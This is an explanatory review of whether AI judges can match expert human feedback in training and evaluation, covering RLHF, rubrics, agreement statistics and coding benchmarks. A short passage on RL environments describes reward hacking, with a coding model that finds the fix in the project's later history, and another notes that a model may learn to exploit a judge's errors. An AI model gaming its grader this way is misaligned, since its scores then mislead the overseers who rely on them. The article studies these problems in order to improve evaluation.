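# When will AI-generated feedback match expert human feedback? Evidence from coding, medicine, law and safety

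## What is expert feedback, and how can an AI supply it?

Expert feedback is a judgment of an AI system's output by a person qualified in the field. For example, a programmer reviews a patch, a doctor grades a reply to a patient, or a lawyer picks the safer of two draft clauses. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use these judgments to train their models and to test the finished product. When another AI model does the judging, the result is called AI feedback and the model is called a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in November 2026, Lambert (2025) describes the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models as unknown, but he is confident that AI feedback has not completely replaced human feedback.

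### How judgments train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. At that stage it continues text fluently but answers questions badly. When Lambert gives a raw model from Meta the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then wanders into senators, executive orders and calendar details about 2009. Later training fixes this by using judgments of answers, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one.

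The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers themselves, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000, and contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
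3. The first model then answered some 31,000 prompts for which nobody had supplied any label. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

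The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, which they declined to call "human values". OpenAI had chosen the 40 contractors using a screening test, and nearly half the prompts in the ranking data asked the model to write a piece of text. When people ask a model about drug interactions or indemnity clauses, a well-briefed generalist can't tell a right answer from one that is only plausible, so the company needs someone from the profession.

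### Four things an expert can sell

Hospitals already use models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician is supposed to check each draft before it goes out. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) warns that drafts needing heavy editing add to the clinician's workload and that poor drafts may reach the patient unedited. So somebody has to judge the drafts. Suppose a woman having radiotherapy writes that she has been short of breath since Tuesday and asks whether this is normal. Draft A answers that it is, acknowledges her worry and gives the clinic's phone number.

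A clinician could attach a *label*, which is a score or a category for a single output. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, collected such labels for AI-drafted replies to 51 real patient messages. Without knowing which system had written each draft, six clinicians rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 and the editing it would need from 1 to 4. Drafts from Epic, the records software company, averaged 2.95 for quality, while drafts from two systems that the hospital managed itself averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Labels are quick to give, but if Draft A gets a 2, the score doesn't show what went wrong. The score also depends a good deal on who gives it. The six clinicians agreed moderately on overall quality and poorly on correctness (weighted kappa of 0.53 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

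A *pairwise preference* is a choice between two drafts. In our example, a second draft, B, tells the patient to go to the emergency department now and ring the clinic afterwards, but offers no sympathy. The clinician picks B, perhaps on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which training usually reduces to a win or loss. Lambert favours this format because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He also points out that the winner only has to beat the alternative and may itself be wrong. Individual choices are noisy, so careful buyers pay for several. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, three to five people judged each pair independently. Nvidia's team kept the three judgments closest together and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. This makes the data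 cleaner, but some of the discarded pairs were presumably the hard ones, where an expert's opinion would have been most useful.

A *written critique* gives the reasons in words, for example, "Reassures her before anyone has examined her, and never mentions emergency care." Nvidia collected critiques from more than 7,000 annotators for *HelpSteer3* (2025), then had separate groups rewrite the answers based on them. Three critics were more useful than one, since different people notice different faults even when they agree on the answer's overall quality.

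The fourth product is a *rubric*, a list of criteria against which anyone can score any answer to the question. Criteria can be general or particular. *Health-SCORE* (2026) pairs the generic rule that an answer should advise urgent care for red-flag symptoms with the specific one that it should send a patient with chest pain or shortness of breath to the emergency department. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a number by adding up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and dividing by the total weight. With their weights, an invented rubric for the breathless patient works out like this:

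| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her to the emergency department | 1.0 (essential) | no | yes |
| Avoids calling the symptom normal before an examination | 0.9 (pitfall) | no | yes |
| Tells her how to reach the clinic | 0.7 (important) | yes | yes |
| Acknowledges her worry | 0.3 (optional) | yes | no |
| Score | 2.9 in total | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

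Labels, preferences and critiques apply to particular drafts, so they become less useful as the model changes. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when it compares answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A rubric is written for a question, so it can score drafts from models that did not exist when the clinician wrote it, provided that a person or a model is available to apply it.

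### Putting a model in the reviewer's place

Anthropic made the first well-known attempt to do without human reviewers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model to decline harmful requests without human labels for harm, using about ten written principles called the "constitution". In the first stage, a helpful but unguarded model answered provocative prompts, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The same model then criticised its answer according to a principle and rewrote it, several times over with different principles, and the researchers trained a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers used those choices to train a reward model and then followed the ordinary RLHF procedure. People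 still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the researchers said they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

Bai and colleagues also remarked that RLHF already relied partly on AI feedback. People supply tens of thousands of rankings, but a reward model trained on those rankings scores the answers during reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI moved the human contribution from choosing between answers to writing the rules for choosing.

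Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for the method. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf model to produce preferences and trained a reward model on them. They also tried direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model and uses the judge's scores directly during training. Both versions did well, but the tests covered summaries and everyday dialogue, where the human standard is an ordinary reader's opinion.

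In specialist fields, the judge usually works from a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), and a rubric as a draw from that distribution conditioned on the prompt x, P(R|x). For this patient, the constitution's principle "avoid harm" becomes the rubric criterion "send her to the emergency department".

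An AI can take over either part of rubric-based feedback, writing the criteria or applying them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians mostly wrote the criteria and a model applied them. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for AI-written notes of medical visits. Before writing, each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes. The team accepted a rubric only if, over three scoring runs by the AI judge, the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Evidently, clinicians who know which note is better still struggle to explain why in terms a model can apply. The team used 1,646 of the rubrics, and the judge produced more than 216,000 scores.

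Models can write the criteria too. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models draft 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, which stood in for the expert. The prompt in *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decisions, gives the model the patient's later record. The model may use that record to decide what a good answer should contain, but must never mention it in the rubric. Clinicians don't have this information when they make the decision, so a model with hindsight could in principle set a better standard than the expert it replaces.

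Some work needs no judge because a *verifier* can check it mechanically. Lambert's example is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A program runs the model's code and checks that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program checks. Verifiers explain much of the early progress in mathematics and coding, but they can't check everything. A program can confirm that the reply to the breathless patient contains the clinic's phone number, but not that the advice is safe.

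### How an RL environment divides the work

Much expert work now goes into RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI. They describe an environment as a set of actions, such as running code or clicking a button, and a context that the actions change, such as a file system or a replica of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds a prompt and a grader, which may be a verifier or an AI judge with a rubric. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces what the better-scoring attempts did. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the task, so several interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%.

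The grader is easy to get wrong because a model trained against it will find any route to a high score, including routes that skip the work. This is called reward hacking. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a coding model looks through a project's later history, which already contains the fix. Their interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

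Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) show how the work is divided in *APEX-Agents*. Their employer, Mercor, recruits professionals for AI companies, and 256 bankers, consultants, lawyers and other experts took part. Teams acted out client projects over five to ten days, creating emails, spreadsheets and slide decks as they went. This produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, each with a model answer and a rubric of about four true-or-false criteria. Colleagues who had not seen the tasks worked through 96 of them from scratch and found a minor fault in one in ten.

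Eight AI agents then tried every task eight times, and an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave roughly 125,000 verdicts, applying each expert-written criterion 64 times. On a sample of 747 verdicts that experts had marked by hand, the judge matched the experts 98.5% of the time. This agreement reflects the criteria as much as the judge, because the experts had already used their expertise to reduce "is this good legal work?" to short statements that are plainly true or false of a document.

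### Why it matters who does the judging

The most obvious reason is cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. The difference is decisive because reinforcement learning needs so many judgments. In a small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), a model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts at every one of 50 steps. That makes 12,800 answers and, at about seven criteria per prompt, some 95,000 verdicts. The AI judge gave all of these verdicts for about $12. Experts had curated the criteria beforehand, but having them apply the criteria as well would have cost far too much.

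Speed also matters. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers must book specialists in coding or mathematics weeks ahead, while the model they are training keeps changing. Avoiding such delays was one motive for Bai and colleagues, who wanted to be able to change what they were training for without collecting new labels.

AI feedback could also help with oversight. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that RLHF can be no better than people's ability to evaluate what a model produces. Its AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", though they also reported bugs that did not exist. As models take on work that few people can check, AI judges may become the only reviewers able to keep up. According to Bai and colleagues,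 this would require the supervising model to grow more capable along with the model it supervises and to stay aligned with what people intended.

An AI judge that falls short of those conditions does different damage than a careless human reviewer. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Twenty tired doctors will err in different directions, so their mistakes largely cancel out. An AI judge that overrates reassuring replies will do so in all 95,000 of its verdicts, and the model being trained will learn to reassure.

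## What would count as matching an expert?

Qualified people often disagree about the same piece of work. An AI judge that sometimes disagrees with an expert may be doing no worse than a second expert would, so its score means little until someone has measured the experts against each other. The natural yardstick is the agreement gap:

agreement gap = expert-expert agreement − judge-expert agreement

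Both figures have to come from the same items, scored on the same scale and compared using the same statistic. Crossover is the point where the gap reaches zero.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, offers a simple comparison between an AI judge and people. Six people each checked 30 replies for a particular fault, so each of 90 replies got two human verdicts. The people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. The gap of 2.2 percentage points is very small, but with a sample this small, another 90 replies could easily have moved the human figure by three points in either direction. These numbers therefore can't settle whether the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

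Crossover concerns the judgments themselves, while training parity holds when experts rate a model trained on AI feedback as highly as one trained on expert feedback. Either could happen without the other. An AI judge that is slightly worse than an expert might still train an equally good model, because it can supply far more judgments for the same money. And a model trained by a judge that matches experts overall might turn out worse if it learns to exploit the judge's few errors.

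### Subtracting luck

Percentages flatter raters when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raters' actual agreement, and p_e is the agreement they would reach by chance if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions.

Suppose two safety reviewers label 100 replies "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 80 of them. If each reviewer uses both labels equally often, they would agree on half the replies by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. Now suppose each reviewer marks 90 replies "safe". Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. In this second case, the ten replies that one reviewer marks "unsafe" are all marked "safe" by the other, so the 80% agreement is no evidence that the reviewers can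 reliably find unsafe replies.

Correcting for chance agreement can also mislead. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs. They warn that a judge with 85% agreement on this benchmark has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. If the three labels (A, B or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages leave out the pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the drop probably comes from how the judges handle ties.

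*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts agreed with each other 66% of the time on 120 MT-Bench items, with a kappa of 0.49. This suggests that a second expert would have scored about as low as the judges' 0.48, though the comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

Two other statistics are common. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea of kappa to any number of raters and to graded scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't detect when one rater is harsher by a constant amount. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

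### Crossover is not perfection

A simple model shows how good a judge has to be to cross over. Assume that each expert's score is the true quality of the work plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. Two experts' scores then correlate only because both reflect true quality, so if the correlation is r, true quality accounts for a share r of the variation in each expert's scores.

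A judge that always reported the truth would correlate with a single expert at √r, or about 0.75 if r is 0.57. The judge can't do better, because the remaining disagreement is the expert's error.

Crossover happens much earlier, when the judge's correlation with an expert reaches 0.57. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, a judge at this point tracks the truth exactly as well as one ordinary expert. As the judge improves further, the gap becomes negative, reaching about −0.18 for a perfect judge.

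### Averages are easier to agree with

Researchers often compare a judge's scores with the average of several experts' scores, because averaging cancels some of the noise. This is reasonable, but it raises everyone's correlation. If two experts correlate at r, the variance of their average is (1 + r) / 2 times that of a single expert's scores. A typical third expert therefore correlates with the average at r / √((1 + r) / 2), which is about 0.64 when r is 0.57, so a judge compared with the average has to beat 0.64.

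In the following table, the last column is an imaginary judge that is slightly worse than an expert.

| Reference standard | Typical expert | Perfect judge | Slightly worse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other expert | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Average of two others | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Average of four others | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The slightly worse judge does worse than the typical expert in every row. But a researcher who compared the judge with an average (0.60) and the experts with each other (0.57) would conclude that the judge had surpassed the experts.

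Real raters can follow this model closely. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) analysed five crowdworkers' ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Pairs of crowdworkers correlated at about 0.49. Given that figure, the model predicts that each crowdworker will correlate with the average of the other four at 0.62, which is what Narayanan found.

Some otherwise careful papers compare a judge's agreement with pooled human labels to the agreement between individual humans. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge has a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 with labels pooled from five experts, while the comparison figures come from pairs of individual experts. The paper also reports the judge's kappa with each expert separately, which ranges from 0.66 to 0.88 and supports much the same conclusion. The choice of comparison matters more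 in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026). Its judge has a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of four annotators, who average only 0.53 with each other. With individual annotators, the judge's kappa is between 0.53 and 0.58, which reduces its lead from about 0.20 to at most about 0.05.

Sometimes the lead disappears. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of how readable 124 pieces of Java code were. The nine raters, all computer science students, had an alpha of 0.23 with each other, while the judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with their median. When He and colleagues instead compared each student with the median of the other eight, the human alpha rose to 0.40. This was higher than the judge's, but with so few items the difference was not statistically significant.

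He and colleagues also explain why judges seem superhuman on contested items. Picking items because three raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters' agreement with each other will be low, but it doesn't guarantee low agreement for an outsider. On code summaries picked this way, the raters' agreement with each other was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo agreed moderately with their median rating. To test the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two raters determine which items counted as contested. The human showed an apparent lead of 0.39 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same items.

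The grading scale also affects how closely model scores match human ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with a statistic that, unlike correlation, falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another. The human and model averages agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although scores within each group were highly consistent on all three. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so coarseness can't explain the difference. On open-ended tasks such as rating chatbot answers, some models' scores on one scale didn't agree well with their own scores on another. Researchers could therefore shrink or widen an agreement gap by changing only the scale.

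### Two formal tests

Small differences between agreement figures may be luck, so several groups have proposed tests that give a yes-or-no answer. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for cases where at least three people have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, see whether the judge or the person left out comes closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both.
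3. Compute the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, ρ_judge, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge, ρ_person. The judge beats this person if ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε by a statistically significant margin.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

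The allowance ε accounts for AI labels being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that over 100 items the judge comes closer on 10, the expert on 15, and they tie on 75. Then ρ_judge is 0.85 and ρ_person is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge easily beats this expert despite doing slightly worse. With 0.1, it doesn't beat the expert, because 100 items are too few to rule out a true shortfall of ten points. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for its price, which is a lower bar than crossover.

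Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of them. But only three datasets had expert annotators, and every model failed on two of those, MT-Bench and SummEval (a set of rated news summaries), even with the generous allowance. Three models did pass on a subset of SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples.

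Whether a model passes depends heavily on the choice of ε. Almost every model failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. It also seems odd to set the lowest bar for matching experts, since mistakes in their work are often the most harmful. Calderon and colleagues say researchers should consider how harmful mistakes would be, but their default values depend only on the type of annotator.

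The test also has a weakness when most labels are the same. The SummEval experts gave 89% of summaries full marks for consistency with the source article. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave full marks most of the time and passed the test on this criterion, while more capable models that used the whole scale failed. Across SummEval as a whole, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. This is the same problem as with the two safety reviewers, and Calderon and colleagues propose a reweighted version of the test to address it.

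*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by the same three researchers and others, replaces one human label per item with the judge's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. The new test doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it can be used on much more of the data that companies collect. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, and choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95. Omar and colleagues chose to test only whether the judge makes agreement worse, because a test for *equal* agreement would reject a judge that made the panel more consistent, even if the judge was better than the people it replaced.

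In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues had three annotators with relevant knowledge compare 1,994 answers to questions about documents with reference answers, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 AI judges did the same task. In the first stage, 36 judges passed because their scores correlated with the average human score at 0.80 or more. In the second stage, the researchers averaged each judge's kappas with the three annotators and compared the result with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. They classed 23 judges within one standard deviation of the human average as "human-like", and four that were more than one standard deviation above it as "super-consistent".

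That makes 27 successes out of 54, but "human-like" is again a looser standard than crossover. Some of the 23 had a kappa as low as 0.753, and only five of the 54 judges scored 0.801 or higher, with the best at 0.813. The labels also depend on a weak estimate of how much people vary, since three annotators form only three pairs. And the reference answer supplied most of the expertise the task required, so the result is little evidence of how well these judges would assess a diagnosis or a contract without one.

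Newer AI judges did not reliably agree more with people. GPT-5's chat version had a kappa of 0.720, compared with 0.811 for the much older Llama 3 70B. Han and colleagues can't say whether the super-consistent judges are better than any one person at identifying the right answer or miss subtleties that people disagree about.

### Reliability without validity

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Norman and colleagues apply this old distinction to AI judges. They call a judge reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if the verdict is right. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. Some runs compared the judge's verdicts with the benchmark's labels, some repeated the same questions three to five times, and some presented each pair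 of answers in both orders to see whether position affected the verdict.

The most repeatable judge was a small model, Qwen 3 8B, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It also had the worst position bias. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers, swapping the order changed 37% of its verdicts, and its kappa with the correct labels was 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased, choosing one position 62 or 63% of the time, with a reliability of 0.988. Asking such a judge five times and taking the majority adds cost without improving the verdict.

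Claude Opus 4.6, however, had almost no position bias and reached a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench. But a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The range is probably narrower on MT-Bench because it measures agreement with people who often disagree with each other, which limits how much higher the better judges can score.

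A human panel can be reliable without being valid. Narayanan analysed news summaries rated by three experts as well as the five crowdworkers, and each panel's average rating was highly reliable (0.79 for experts, allowing for panel size, and 0.83 for crowdworkers). But the same AI judge correlated with the experts at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers at 0.04. The experts did no better than the judge at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings. The ratings were meant to compare the systems that wrote the summaries. The experts' scores did vary with the system, but the crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system. Correcting for noise would not have revealed this problem, because the crowdworkers' average rating was reliable.

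### When experts are the wrong yardstick

The noise model assumes that experts' errors are independent. Real experts read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so they sometimes make the same mistakes, which look like agreement about the truth. Suppose again that experts correlate at 0.57, but that part of what they have in common is error. If the truth accounts for a share t of the variation in their scores, a perfect judge correlates with an expert at √t. This falls below 0.57 when t is less than 0.57², or about 0.32. A perfect judge therefore fails to cross over once shared error makes up more than 43% of what experts have in common. A judge that has learned the experts' shared mistakes correlates with them more strongly than a perfect judge does.

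The way researchers run a study can also raise agreement among experts. Narayanan notes that the summary experts worked in two rounds and could see each other's scores in the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that increase presumably came from correcting careless slips, and some may have come from deference. A judge that would have matched the experts after the first round could therefore be far behind them after the second without having changed. Independent ratings are the fairer comparison for a judge meant to replace one expert working alone, but a judge meant to replace a panel that confers should have to meet the panel's standard.

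Disagreement about values causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of safety reviewers think a chatbot should answer a frank question about drug use, because people will take the drugs anyway, and 40% think it should refuse. Two reviewers picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random reviewer 60% of the time, so it passes crossover by eight points just by consistently taking one side, without judging any better than the reviewers. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote or, for numerical scores, the average. That makes sense when reviewers disagree because of random error, but not when they disagree on principle.

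Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. They suggest running the test separately within each group when researchers know which group each annotator belongs to. For the drug question, this would mean reporting the judge's agreement with each camp and leaving the choice between them to whoever is responsible for the chatbot's policy. Calling agreement with one camp "expert level" would hide that choice.

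Agreement with experts is hardest to interpret when the judge is right and the experts are wrong. Every such item counts as a disagreement, so a judge that improves by catching experts' errors can end up with a wider gap. This could realistically happen, since OpenAI's critic models have already caught errors that human raters missed. Agreement figures alone can't distinguish such a judge from one that is mistaken.

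One remedy is to show experts the judge's reasons on the disputed items again, without revealing their source, and count how many change their minds. A persuasive judge might convince some experts even when it is wrong, so outcomes such as a biopsy result or a test that the code later fails are a better check where they exist. For claims that a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend scoring both against known answers, with ε set to zero.

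## How close is AI feedback to expert review of code?

When programmers fix a bug in a well-run project, they usually also write a test, a short program that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The test records part of their judgment in a form that a computer can apply. Years later, an AI company can use it to label thousands of attempts by a model at almost no cost and without contacting the programmers.

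SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned this supply of old tests into a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) that people had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must pass every test in two groups, none of which the model sees. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second group already pass on the original code and should still pass afterward, which checks that the patch broke nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers pick out 500 sound problems to form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

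Code had a head start because medicine and law have no comparable stock of ready-made tests. But these tests only check what the code does when it runs. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions, leaves unrelated code alone and will be easy to modify later.

### A working patch that fails review

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The program printed warnings from many places in its code. The task was to route them through a new function, LOG_WARNING(), which adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled them like this (simplified):

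```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line of the warning\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, and LOG_WARNING() writes there too, so the user sees both lines in the right place and the patch would pass any test of the program's output. It still fails the benchmark, because the maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project) only if every line went through LOG_WARNING(). If somebody later changed LOG_WARNING() to write to a log file, Opus's version would send the first line of each warning to the file and the rest to the screen.

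Another maintainer might have accepted the patch with a comment. The task description required the new function wherever the program printed a message starting with "warning:", and the later lines don't start that way. The objection also concerns a change that nobody has made yet, so its seriousness depends on how the reviewer expects the project to develop, and experts can reasonably differ about that.

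### What maintainers make of patches that pass

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how often patches that pass tests would also pass a real review (METR, 2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

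Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among maintainers. To estimate that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50% of the human level. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. These differences imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%.

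The 68% used as the divisor is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted difference between 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The tests are still clearly more lenient than the maintainers across the whole range.

The 68% is an even weaker measure of agreement between experts. The projects had merged all 47 patches, so the figure shows how often a later reviewer overturns an acceptance, but not a rejection. Cohen's kappa would be zero whatever the maintainers decided, because the original verdict never varied. Conditions had also changed, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement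 was probably about finishing touches.

METR sorted the maintainers' objections to the AI patches into three main kinds: poor code quality (such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's standards), damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the issue properly. The last is the most worrying because every patch in the main comparison had passed tests meant to catch it. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches with faults in their core function. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

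Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on who or what judges its work. When tests were the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that would take a person about 50 minutes, but this fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers decided. Scores based on maintainers' decisions also seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR regards this as weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes.

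METR does not treat these results as evidence of a limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems, and models have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is better evidence of how well tests work as feedback. A company that used these tests as training labels would reward many patches that experts would send back, even before a model learned to exploit gaps in the tests.

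### Turning a maintainer's standards into a grader

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to automate the maintainer's decision. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote down what a patch must do to be merged. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, largely keeps the grading method that Lu and colleagues described in June:

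| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests |
| It solves a problem with many valid solutions | An AI model adapts the tests to the patch's own names and wording, then the tests run |
| It builds cleanly and breaks nothing else | Runs commands in the project, such as style checks |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
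| It changes only what it needs to | Counts files and lines, sometimes with an AI model checking what kind of change it is |
| The code is well written | An AI model reads the patch against written instructions and gives a score |

Some of the criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

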